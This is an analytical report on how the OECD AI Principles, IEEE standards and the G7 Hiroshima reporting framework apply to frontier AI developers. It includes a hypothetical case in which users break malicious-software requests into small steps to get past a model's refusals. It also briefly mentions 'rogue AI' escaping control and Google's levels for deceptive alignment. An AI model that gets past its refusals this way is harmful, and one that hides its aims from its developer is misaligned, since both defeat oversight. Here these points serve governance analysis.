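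| Subject | 2019 | Now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives (definition) | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | Objectives are not always spelled out |
| Outputs (definition) | No mention of content | Content included | To make clear that generative AI is covered |
| Adaptiveness (definition) | Absent | Included | Some systems evolve after deployment |
| Disinformation (1.2a) | Absent | AI actors should address it | Increasingly convincing synthetic content |
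| Misuse (1.2b) | Absent from this clause | Safeguards should address it | People can repurpose AI systems |
| Override and repair (1.4b) | Absent | Included | Concern about loss of control |
| Traceability and risk management | Under safety (1.4) | Under accountability (1.5) | They apply to every principle |
| Listed risks (1.5c) | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Human rights, labour and intellectual property added | Partly disputes over generative AI and copyright |

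The revisions made the text more relevant to frontier AI without changing its structure. Every new duty on AI actors is still worded as a "should".

### What the 2024 report found

The OECD drew on three kinds of evidence. The first was a survey, running since 2020, in which national contact points report their AI policies twice a year. It covered 70 jurisdictions by early 2024. The second was the OECD's earlier reviews of implementation, published in 2021 and 2023. The third was a questionnaire sent to government delegates in December 2023 about difficulties, relevance and the risks of advanced AI.

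By January 2024 the policy database held 1,020 initiatives, and adherents had reported 850 of them. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The UK based its cross-sector principles for regulators on the OECD principles, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them in their national strategies.

The OECD concluded that there was evidence of "progress by Adherents" on each of the ten principles and recommendations. This finding is weaker than it sounds because governments reported on themselves and the database counts policies without measuring their effects. A strategy that mentions transparency counts towards the transparency principle even if no company became more transparent. Several examples were not yet law, including a Canadian AI bill that the OECD cited under three principles. The examples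 for safety (1.4) include impact assessments for Canadian federal agencies, a Turkish data inventory and laws on self-driving cars, but none concerns a company that trains large general-purpose models.

Only seventeen respondents to the questionnaire chose the main opportunities of generative AI, and only seven chose the main risks. There were 46 adherent states at the time, yet the OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks.

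Even so, the complaints are informative, since governments had little reason to criticise a text they had signed. Their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. Several wanted technical standards and certification based on the principles, and some wanted a mechanism to monitor and report on progress. One adherent said more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with the risks of frontier AI, and asked for further standards and methods of assurance. Several adherents thought the principles might not be enough without measures such as regulation.

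The OECD concluded that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall" and proposed the revisions that the Council adopted within days. The revisions filled some gaps in subject matter but did little to meet the request for monitoring. The OECD has since improved how it measures governments' implementation of the Recommendation. In the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index, the OECD (2026) combines 28 indicators to compare member countries. The index is based on the five recommendations to governments, so it does not measure whether AI actors follow the five principles.

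### Adherents and the G20

At the end of 2023, the adherents to the Principles were the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In May 2024, the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the EU. Its overview page still gave 47 in early 2026, but the current number is most likely 48, including Saudi Arabia.

The principles also reached China, India and Russia, none of which was an adherent, through the G20, the group of major economies. G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which drew on the OECD's 2019 wording, at their Osaka summit. The clauses on overriding a system and on safeguards against misuse, which are among the most relevant to frontier AI, were added to the OECD principles later.

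### Testing the qualifiers

The OECD AI Principles qualify most of the duties they place on AI actors. The phrase "consistent with the state of the art", or a close variant, appears in four places, and other duties depend on the context, the actor's role or what is "appropriate".

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that normally refuses to write malicious software. Its testers find that when a user breaks such a request into small steps, the model complies in about 4% of attempts. A fix would take two months, and a competitor is launching next week.

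| Clause | Strict reading | Lax reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2b: safeguards suited to the context and the state of the art | Monitor for the technique and block accounts that use it | Ban malicious use in the terms of service and keep the usual filters, since no developer stops every attempt |
| 1.3: meaningful information, appropriate to the context | Publish the failure rate and describe the weakness | Warn that safeguards can fail, since details would help attackers |
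| 1.4a: no unreasonable risk under foreseeable misuse | Delay the release until the fix works | Release now, since competing models fail about as often |
| 1.4b: ability to override or repair, as appropriate | Keep staff on call to withdraw the model within an hour | Repair the flaw in the next scheduled update |
| 1.5c: risk management based on role and ability to act | Warn business customers and retest every week | Record the flaw, assign it an owner and leave customers to add filters |

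Doing everything in the middle column would take a developer two months and might lose it customers. A developer that followed the right-hand column instead would launch on time and could still write a truthful statement of how it had applied each clause.

"State of the art" is the most ambiguous of the qualifiers, and the Recommendation doesn't define it. It could mean the best protection anyone has achieved, in which case the standard rises whenever one developer finds a better method. It could also mean what developers generally do, in which case a flaw they all share is acceptable. "Based on their roles" causes a different problem when several companies are involved, because the developer and its customers can each expect the other to filter harmful requests.

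The lax reading is weakest on 1.4a, which doesn't mention roles or the state of the art. The developer knows about the misuse and has measured it, so it can only argue that the risk isn't "unreasonable". Its competitors' practices are some evidence of what is reasonable, but weak evidence if those competitors are all in a hurry.

A developer that knew of weaknesses but told customers it knew of none, or that deleted the test results, would clearly violate the OECD principles' transparency and traceability clauses. A developer with no process for managing risk would also violate the principles. The minimum standard is therefore roughly that developers look for problems, keep records, don't mislead people and have some means of intervening. The principles don't determine when a known problem is serious enough to stop a release, which is the most important decision here.

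### The OECD's case for flexible wording

OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the 2024 update, defends this approach. It argues that non-binding principles let countries with different cultures, wealth and legal traditions adapt the text at a manageable pace, while more prescriptive rules would suit fewer countries and struggle to keep up with the technology. On this view, shared principles and definitions allow national laws to differ without conflicting, which matters to a developer that sells the same model in many countries.

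The signatories to the OECD AI Principles regulate AI very differently. The EU has a comprehensive AI law, while the UK has left AI mainly to existing regulators. They would probably not have agreed on failure rates or on rules for delaying a release. The qualifiers in the principles can also make a duty stricter over time, if a court or regulator borrows the wording and expects developers to use better safeguards as they become available.

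The OECD also argues that the principles are actionable because they address "tangible" risks such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and says it deals with hypothetical scenarios elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with clause 1.4b, which came partly from concern about losing control of AI. The adherents' main complaint, that the principles were hard to put into practice, also conflicts with the claim that they are actionable. Many governments could sign the principles because they are flexible, but that flexibility doesn't help an engineer decide whether to release a flawed model.

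The OECD has tried to make up for this with guidance. Its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (OECD, 2026) lists a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and metrics, due diligence guidance for companies and a framework through which developers report on their own practices. It also describes a policy toolkit to help governments assess how closely they follow the principles, with "practical, non-prescriptive" advice. The due diligence guidance is the most relevant to the example above because it is meant to help companies set up internal systems for finding and responding to risks. But the developer with the 4% failure rate already has such a system, since its testers found the flaw, and it still has to decide whether to wait two months.

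## What do the IEEE standards require, and do any cover frontier models?

Governments told the OECD that its principles were hard to put into practice. IEEE standards ought to help, because they set out what engineers should do and in what order. The five published documents that matter most to an AI developer cover ethical design (IEEE 7000), transparency (7001), bias (7003), fail-safe design (7009) and organisational governance (2863). The IEEE authorised all five projects before ChatGPT came out, and none is specific to frontier models. Most IEEE documents that do address large models and AI agents are still drafts.

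### How the IEEE makes a standard

A group that wants a new standard normally has six months from its first meeting to submit a project authorisation request. If the Standards Board approves it, the project gets a number beginning with P and has four years to finish. After that, IEEE SA rules require the group to ask for an extension or risk losing the project. When the Board approves the finished document, the number loses its P and gains a year, so P7009 became IEEE 7009-2024.

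The working group writes the draft, and a separate balloting group votes on it. Voters classify themselves by their interest in the subject, for example as producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, including abstentions, and at least 75% of those voting for or against must approve. A vote against counts only if the voter explains the objection.

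During the ballot, anyone can also buy the draft and comment on it in a 60-day public review. The working group has to answer every comment and try to resolve the objections, but it can go ahead without satisfying everyone. It then sends the draft and the unresolved objections to a review committee, which advises the Board. According to IEEE SA, the committee bases its approval on whether the group followed the required procedures. Board approval is therefore good evidence that a balanced group agreed on a method, but much weaker evidence that the method works, since the IEEE doesn't test what its volunteers write.

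IEEE SA also has trial-use standards, for technology so new that the concepts are still developing. These expire sooner than its other standards, after three years at most, and users can comment before the IEEE decides whether to make them permanent. They seem to suit frontier AI, but the only project labelled "trial-use" on the IEEE AI committee's list of active projects is about reconstructing 3D objects from photographs.

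### Who takes part and what it costs

Working group meetings are open to anyone interested in the subject, and participants must disclose their employer and other affiliations. Voting in a ballot of individuals requires IEEE SA membership or a fee for that ballot, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022). In a ballot of companies and other entities, each one must declare that it isn't paying for another voter's participation to influence the result.

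The working group for IEEE 7000 had 43 members, and 77 people voted on the draft, including the group's chair and vice-chair. They were volunteers, and the IEEE did not pay them. With so few people involved, a few employees of a frontier developer could have a real effect on a similar standard if their employer gave them the time, and so could a few of the developer's critics.

The standards are cheap or free to read. In January 2023, IEEE SA's *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance* announced free downloads of selected AI standards. Hong reported in *Engineers Launch Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance Standards* that the programme opened with seven, including those on ethical design and transparency. It has since added IEEE 7009. A reseller charges 102 US dollars for IEEE SA's approved draft of IEEE 2863. A frontier developer can easily afford that,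 but free access helps journalists and small charities check a company's claim to follow a standard.

### IEEE 7000: turning values into requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 is a procedure for working out which values a system affects and then building them into its design. It applies to "all kinds of products and services", including AI systems. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, adopted it a year later, and the contents page of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) lists five processes:

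1. exploring the concept of operations and the context
2. eliciting and prioritising ethical values
3. defining ethical requirements
4. ethical risk-based design
5. transparency management

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the method works. Spiekermann and Winkler both belonged to the IEEE 7000 working group, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair. One of their examples is an app that tracks people's locations inside a fashion shop with many older customers.

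The team first describes what the system will do, where, and for whom. The team and outside stakeholders then answer three questions, each drawn from a tradition in moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if people used it at scale. The virtue ethics question is how using it would affect people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which principles those answering consider so important that they want society to keep them. If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

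The team groups the answers around "core values". In the shop, one core value was helpfulness, and quick access to a sales assistant was a "value quality" that contributed to it. A large green help button, the feature that provided this access, was a "value disposition". Because people rarely think of everything, the team adds missing values to each group from the law and the philosophical literature. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups using seven criteria, such as whether the organisation is using people merely as a means to an end.

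The last criterion is whether the organisation "considers existing ethical guidelines", which could include the UNESCO and OECD texts. Spiekermann and Winkler don't want teams to start from such lists, because a team that has just read one may find only what is on it. But they want the ranking to respect law and international commitments. In the shop, this could move privacy back above helpfulness.

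Next, the team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement" and records it in a value register. For informed consent, the requirement might be that the information is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software. If there is a help button, for example, the shop needs enough staff to answer it. The technical requirements go through a risk-based design process, which leads to specific features. Anyone with the register can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

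Requirements can include numerical thresholds that a tester or certifier can use later, but the team sets the thresholds itself. If two companies built the same product, the one with strict thresholds could fail its own test while the one with lax thresholds passed.

The published standard also requires less of the organisation using it than its advocates suggest. Spiekermann and Winkler write that certain conditions "must also be met", including an open project culture and enough time for ethical work. The standard presents these conditions in an introduction that is formally not part of the text, and only as things that make the method easier to apply.

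### What trials of IEEE 7000 found

The published trials are small and come from people who developed the method. At the Vienna University of Economics and Business, one group of students read a list of values that included privacy, then analysed the shop app and named privacy as the main ethical issue. A second group didn't read the list but visited the shop and talked to older customers. They found that helpfulness mattered most, and that customers cared less about privacy if they got help in return. Spiekermann and Winkler cite this as evidence that lists can narrow people's thinking. They may well be right, but only the second group visited the shop, and the visit could explain the result as easily as the list.

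In three other case studies, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 63 values that the platform could promote and 54 ways it could violate values. The method therefore produces many more concerns than the five or so principles on a typical list. These figures don't show that the resulting product is better. Testing that would require building similar products with and without the method and comparing them.

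*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, an earlier paper by Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), acknowledges some of the difficulties. It is hard to measure how ethical a system is and to combine ethical requirements with ordinary ones. It is also unclear who is responsible when a product depends on a network of services that its maker can hardly control. This last problem is especially serious for companies that build on a frontier model.

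### Applying IEEE 7000 to a chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a frontier developer's model to answer customers' questions about medicines. It decides to follow IEEE 7000.

| Process | What the pharmacy chain does | What it needs from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Lists the people affected, such as patients, carers and pharmacists, and decides that the chatbot will not recommend prescription drugs | A clear account of what the model does badly |
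| Values | Asks the three questions and ranks safety above convenience | Nothing |
| Requirements | Writes: "If a customer mentions an overdose, the first reply gives the emergency number in at least 99 of 100 tests" | A model that behaves the same way next month |
| Risk-based design | Looks for ways this could fail, such as misspelt drug names, and adds a separate filter for emergencies | Results of the developer's own safety tests |
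| Transparency | Tells customers and pharmacists what the chatbot can't do | Notice before the model changes |

The exercise is worth doing because, without it, the chain might never have set a figure for overdoses or asked what happens to customers who gradually stop talking to a pharmacist. But the chain can only request the items in the last column. If the developer replaces the model, the chatbot might pass 93 of 100 tests instead of 99, and the chain would find out only by testing again. The developer doesn't claim to follow IEEE 7000, so it owes the chain only what their contract provides.

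A frontier developer could use the method, though more easily for a finished chatbot than for the underlying model. The standard has a section on the "specified context of use", and a general-purpose model has no such context. For a chatbot, the method could help the developer decide how it should talk to people. Spiekermann and Winkler compare two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the assistant of the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. Each answer promotes a different value, and a developer whose chatbot talks to millions of people has good reason to choose between them deliberately.

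IEEE 7000 would be less useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because it relies mainly on what stakeholders say they care about. They might all agree that the model must not help anyone make a weapon, but somebody still has to test whether it can. The standard has an annex on control over AI systems, but the annex is about two pages long and "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements.

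### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 sets its own thresholds, whereas IEEE 7000 leaves them to each team. The standard's IEEE library record (IEEE, 2021) lists "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, including those with no physical body. UNESCO had called for such levels in almost the same words.

The standard defines separate transparency levels for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that an assessor can use the standard to measure how transparent an existing system is, or a designer or buyer can use it to specify the levels before anyone builds the system. The pharmacy chain could therefore put a level for each group in its contract with a supplier.

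A system can reach different levels of transparency for different groups. If the chain keeps a complete log of every conversation, it can do well on transparency for investigators, who need to reconstruct what happened. The higher levels for users are harder to reach because they involve a system that can explain what it has just done, or what it would do in another situation. A chatbot built on a frontier model will readily produce such an explanation, but the explanation may not match the process that led to the answer. An assessor who checked only that the chatbot explains itself would rate it too highly.

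The standard's background helps to explain this weakness. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presented the draft in a robotics journal, and Winfield works at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. A robot that follows written rules can report which rule it applied. According to *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of AI in industry, the finished standard also addresses recommender systems and chatbots for medical diagnosis, so the pharmacy's chatbot is close to a use it covers. The underlying model is further from those uses, because outsiders most want frontier developers to be transparent about training and test results from before the system has any users.

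### Bias, fail-safes and governance

IEEE 7003-2024 sets out processes for finding and reducing unwanted algorithmic bias while building a system, including how to choose the data used to test for it. It also covers application boundaries, meaning the uses for which the developer has designed and validated an algorithm. Such boundaries make sense for a tool that screens job applicants, which a company might test on applications for office jobs and then wrongly use to hire drivers. A frontier developer would have to include almost every use within its boundary, or test a much smaller set and tell customers it hasn't tested the rest.

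The *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE SA, 2024), or IEEE 7009, is the IEEE's nearest equivalent to the OECD's clause on overriding and repairing systems. It provides methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safes, which are mechanisms that bring a system to a safe condition when something goes wrong. The IEEE expects developers, regulators and users to rely on the standard.

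The original project plan included procedures for rating how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The abstract of the finished standard doesn't mention a scale. Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework", which suggests that an assessor would check a fail-safe against requirements instead of grading it. Wallace chairs the working group and has published its list of research sources, which now has 505 entries, including 365 systematic reviews and 70 individual empirical studies. Wallace warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard.

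*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written during the drafting, attributes failures to stress from the environment, worn components and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. Worn components are irrelevant to a language model, but the third cause fairly describes what goes wrong when an AI agent misunderstands a task. The remedy differs, however, because a delivery robot can usually stop at the side of the road, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them split between two systems. The agent's designer has to define a safe condition for every type of task, which is difficult because a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks.

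The working group is now writing an extension, P7009.1, on how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously. Wallace's search terms for it include "near miss", "incident" and "root cause analysis", so it will probably draw on how industries such as aviation learn from accidents. The extension may be more useful to frontier developers than the main standard, because they often discover unwanted behaviour only after it happens.

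IEEE 2863-2026 covers organisations rather than products, so a model's lack of a fixed purpose matters less. IEEE SA described the project's original scope as covering safety, transparency, accountability, bias, auditing and staff training. The approved version sets out principles, processes for implementing them, and case studies, some of which show how to resolve tensions between principles. UNESCO left resolving such tensions to a "contextual assessment".

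It could help a developer decide whether to delay a release because of a known flaw. The board could settle in advance who makes that decision and what evidence they need. But the wording is weak even for a recommended practice, since IEEE SA says only that a governing body "should consider" the principles and processes.

### Drafts on large models and agents

The IEEE SA Standards Board's latest approvals include one standard specifically about large language models, IEEE 3549-2026. It covers inference optimisation (running a trained model more efficiently), not safety. The Board also approved IEEE 7015-2026, on AI literacy and skills.

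The more relevant documents are listed in IEEE SA's *Active PARs*, the AI committee's list of authorised projects. The list includes projects on large models, but also on poultry farming and food waste in schools. The table shows the status of the relevant projects in about September 2026, and adds P8000.1, which belongs to a different committee. None of these documents was in force.

| Project | Subject | Status |
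|---|---|---|
| P3395 | Safeguards and controls for AI models | Drafting |
| P3396 | Defining and evaluating AI risk and safety | Drafting |
| P3426 | Measuring the capabilities of foundation models | Drafting |
| P3709 | Framework for agentic AI | Drafting |
| P3777 | Benchmarks for AI agents | Drafting |
| P7018 | Security of generative pretrained models | Drafting |
| P3394 | Interfaces for language model agents | Inviting people to join the ballot |
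| P3462 | Child safety in generative models | On the review committee's September agenda |
| P8000.1 | Scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems | Working group approved a first draft in April |

#### P3395: safeguards against malicious use and rogue AI

Of these, P3395 is the closest to the concerns of frontier developers' safety frameworks. Its scope lists "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's", the same four headings that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses for catastrophic risks from AI. "Rogue AI" refers to systems that escape human control, which the IEEE had already discussed in a chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The OECD's principles address loss of control only indirectly, and UNESCO's Recommendation omits it.

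A standard on safeguards for AI models could help reduce malicious use, for example by requiring developers to test whether users can get around a model's refusals. It can do very little about an AI race, because that risk comes from competition between companies or countries, and a developer that follows the standard is still under pressure from those that don't.

The scope is also vague about how detailed the standard will be. It lists terminology, potential applications and "a risk abatement strategy", but the standard will describe the applications only "in general". As a full standard, P3395 should contain mandatory requirements for anyone who claims to conform. Its usefulness will depend on whether those requirements include specific tests, thresholds or security measures.

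#### P3396 and P3426: evaluating risk and capability

P3396 is a recommended practice, so it will advise more than it requires. The project began in September 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk*. It is meant as a framework for evaluating risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility "while preserving the benefits of innovation". Its scope refers to the life cycle of AI applications, so it is somewhat unclear how much it will address the training of the underlying model.

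P3426 is IEEE SA's *Standard for Defining and Measuring the Capabilities of AI Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, so the term includes frontier models. The IEEE authorised the project for four years in December 2023, so the authorisation expires at the end of 2027 unless it is extended.

The draft is meant to measure models' perception, cognition and learning, "drawing inspiration" from human IQ tests. This could help buyers compare models, but checking for dangerous capabilities is a different task. A high score on a general reasoning test doesn't show whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The scope mentions ethical considerations only in connection with how the evaluation works.

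Some related drafts may fill part of the gap. P3419, on evaluating large language models, includes safety among the qualities to assess. P7018 addresses security risks in developing, deploying and using generative pretrained models. That could include the theft of model weights, which neither UNESCO's Recommendation nor its impact assessment mentions, although P7018's scope doesn't mention weights either.

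#### P3709 and P3777: agents

Agents act over many steps, so they raise questions about permission and supervision that a chatbot doesn't. The two-sentence scope of IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, or P3709, is to provide a technical framework for agentic AI that addresses "commercial utilization" and includes specific technical requirements. The scope neither calls for requirements on human oversight nor rules them out. The IEEE authorised the standard only in September 2025.

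P3777 is more specific, and is meant to define performance metrics, test methods and reporting rules so that people can reproduce and compare the results of tests on agents. Its preferred measures are "objective, binary evaluation measures", which an agent either passes or fails. It is easy to score this way whether an agent booked the right flight, or whether it asked for approval before it deleted a file. The second would be a practical test of UNESCO's rule on irreversible decisions. The scope says that the dimensions "may include" robustness and ethical compliance as well as efficiency, so the working group could still produce a benchmark that measures mostly speed and success.

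The drafts nearest to completion are narrower. P3394 covers how applications, agents and people communicate with one another, including how an add-on to a language model proves it has permission to act. P3462 recommends safeguards against child sexual abuse in the development, deployment and maintenance of generative models. It applies to both published and closed models, and if the Board approves it, it will directly address companies that train frontier models. It had reached the review committee's agenda by September 2026, so it could be in force well before any of the broader safety drafts.

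#### P8000.1: trust scores

P8000.1 is IEEE SA's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* of AI systems. The method gives a system seven separate scores, including ones for accountability, human oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency. It applies to individual components as well as complete systems, so an assessor could in principle score a frontier model before anyone builds a product on it.

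With separate scores, a developer can't use a good privacy score to hide a poor safety score. But the standard also lets assessors select criteria to match "regional norms, legal systems, and cultural values", which makes scores harder to compare. The same model could get a higher oversight score in one country than in another because the assessors used different criteria.

The method builds on Joint Specification V1.0, which its backers contributed to the working group. MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, has also used the specification, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. The working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026, and the Standards Board approved a change to the project in June. The method is intended as the basis for a rating service and a certification programme, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*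 page.

### CertifAIEd

The IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, certifies both products and people who complete its training. Its main criteria concern transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, the assessment is also meant to keep products in line with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

*AI Certification* (2021), a study of several certification schemes, criticised the programme while it was still in development under another name. At that point, a developer was to follow a checklist of recommendations and could then display a quality mark. The IEEE hadn't decided whether an auditor would verify the answers. The study argued that companies would make substantive changes only if consumer demand was strong or audits were compulsory. It also recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability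 and bias, and more attention to the context in which a system operates.

The IEEE has since dealt with part of this by using trained assessors. IEEE SA counted 167 of them in 28 countries. The seven scores in P8000.1 would go further than the separate marks proposed in the study. But certification is still voluntary, so it depends on customers asking for it.

There is less evidence about who uses the product certificate. When IEEE SA announced free access to its standards in 2023, the supporters it quoted were TÜV SÜD, a testing company, and Ernst & Young, a consultancy. Both praised the certification work and can earn money helping clients with standards and compliance. The announcement named no frontier developer. The number of assessors shows that people want to offer the service, but it doesn't measure how many companies have bought it.

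Certifying a frontier model would be difficult even if its developer wanted the mark, because the model has no single purpose to assess and the developer may replace it within months. The pharmacy would then learn little about the model it is using from a certificate for the old version.

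## What do frontier developers disclose through the OECD's reporting framework?

Only governments can adhere to the OECD AI Principles, but companies can now report to the OECD in their own names. The Hiroshima reporting framework is an OECD-run questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they apply a voluntary code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Most questions are about the organisation, so a report, unlike a certificate, doesn't go out of date with every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported twice since the framework opened in February 2025, and Google very probably has too.

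### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its May 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. It led to guiding principles for all AI actors and a more detailed International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, dated 30 October 2023 (*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The Code encourages developers to take 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly, authenticating content and developing technical standards (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

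According to the OECD's *HAIP Brand* page, the Code "builds on the internationally recognized OECD AI Principles". In the first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, some questions correspond to specific principles. Principle 1.3 calls for information about capabilities and limitations, and the questionnaire asks whether a developer publishes reports on these, how often it updates them, and whether they include the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Principle 1.4a calls for secure systems, and the matching questions cover who can access unreleased model weights and whether the developer has a programme to detect insider threats. These questions relate much more closely to a frontier developer's work than anything in UNESCO's Recommendation does.

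Other parts of the principles have no matching question. The OECD's clause on overriding or decommissioning a system is newer than the Code, and the first version of the reporting framework has no question about whether a developer could shut a system down. It also has no question about whether a developer has ever delayed a release because of a test result. The developer in the earlier example, whose model wrote malicious software in 4% of attempts, could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the flaw.

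### The questionnaire and its rules

In March 2024 the G7 committed itself to monitoring how developers apply the Code, and it asked the OECD to find a way to do so. After a pilot that summer, the OECD launched the framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
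3. transparency about advanced AI systems
4. governance and incidents
5. showing people when they are dealing with AI or its output
6. safety research
7. benefits to society

Developers can answer nearly all the questions in their own words, with no length limit. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information. This is little work for a company with a policy department, and it suggests that the OECD expected developers to summarise existing practices without doing new testing.

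According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must report at least every 12 months, answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered everything and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of the report. The OECD then publishes the report in full on its AI policy site, under the organisation's name.

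Organisations that commit to the Code and report can appear under the "HAIP Brand" logo. The OECD states that this is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they comply with the Code. It may remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The staff don't check the substance of reports, so evidence of inaccurate information or inconsistent conduct would probably have to come from others, such as an employee or a journalist.

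### Who has reported

When the framework launched, thirteen companies committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application*. All thirteen reported, though Amazon did so six months after the April 2025 deadline. The first round produced 25 reports.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. By the end of November, its register listed 35 new reports, 31 of them published on 2 October. The table shows the reporting status of the main developers of large models.

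| Developer | First round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | Probably 2 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Cohere | No report | 2 October 2026 |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | No report, but pledged one |
| Mistral | No report | No report, but pledged one |
| Meta | No report | No report |
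| xAI | No report | No report |

Google's second entry is uncertain because the register lists one unnamed American report in each round. The date of the 2025 one matches Google's report, so the 2026 one is probably Google's too.

No Chinese developer appears in either round, and none is eligible. An organisation must be based in an OECD member country, a country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles or a member of the Global Partnership on AI. Bogen and colleagues point out that this rule also excludes organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. Meta and xAI are also absent, although both are American and therefore eligible.

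When version 2.0 opened, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under it. Only about 20 of them were in the register six months later. The rest may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but pledges have so far been a less reliable indicator of who will report than they were in 2025. Anthropic reported without being on the list of pledging organisations. Nine of the 25 first-round participants, including Amazon, had not reported again for more than a year.

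Participation has also shifted away from the companies the Code was written for. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no reports in the first round. One was from RATP, the Paris transport operator. A preparatory school in Korea has reported twice. The shift is partly deliberate, since the OECD (2026) wanted the new version to reach "beyond large model developers" to smaller firms and to companies that deploy AI. A hospital choosing between suppliers may well find these companies' reports useful. But the longer list of participants makes it easier to overlook that Meta, xAI and Mistral are missing from both rounds.

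### Three answers on risk thresholds

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". That phrase resembles the wording of Principle 1.4a, so the answers could in theory supply the definition the OECD left out.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before OpenAI can deploy it, and that a model with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. This commitment applies before release as well as after. But OpenAI doesn't explain in this answer what a model has to be able to do to score "High", or who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

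Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "Critical Capability Levels", with one set for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Google also runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, set so that Google learns a model may be approaching a critical level before the next round of tests. Without such a threshold, a developer that tests only occasionally could miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Google's answer gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't list the levels.

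One answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered more than 30 of the 39 questions in roughly this way, including the one about protecting model weights.

The OpenAI and Google answers mostly condense what each company had already published in its safety framework. OpenAI adds that its ordinary risk management rates risks by likelihood and impact and sorts them into acceptable, in need of mitigation, and unacceptable. It also seems to have mixed two versions of its framework. Its OECD report lists "model autonomy" among the framework's risks, but that was a category in the first version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has the same date as the report and tracks three areas: biological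 and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

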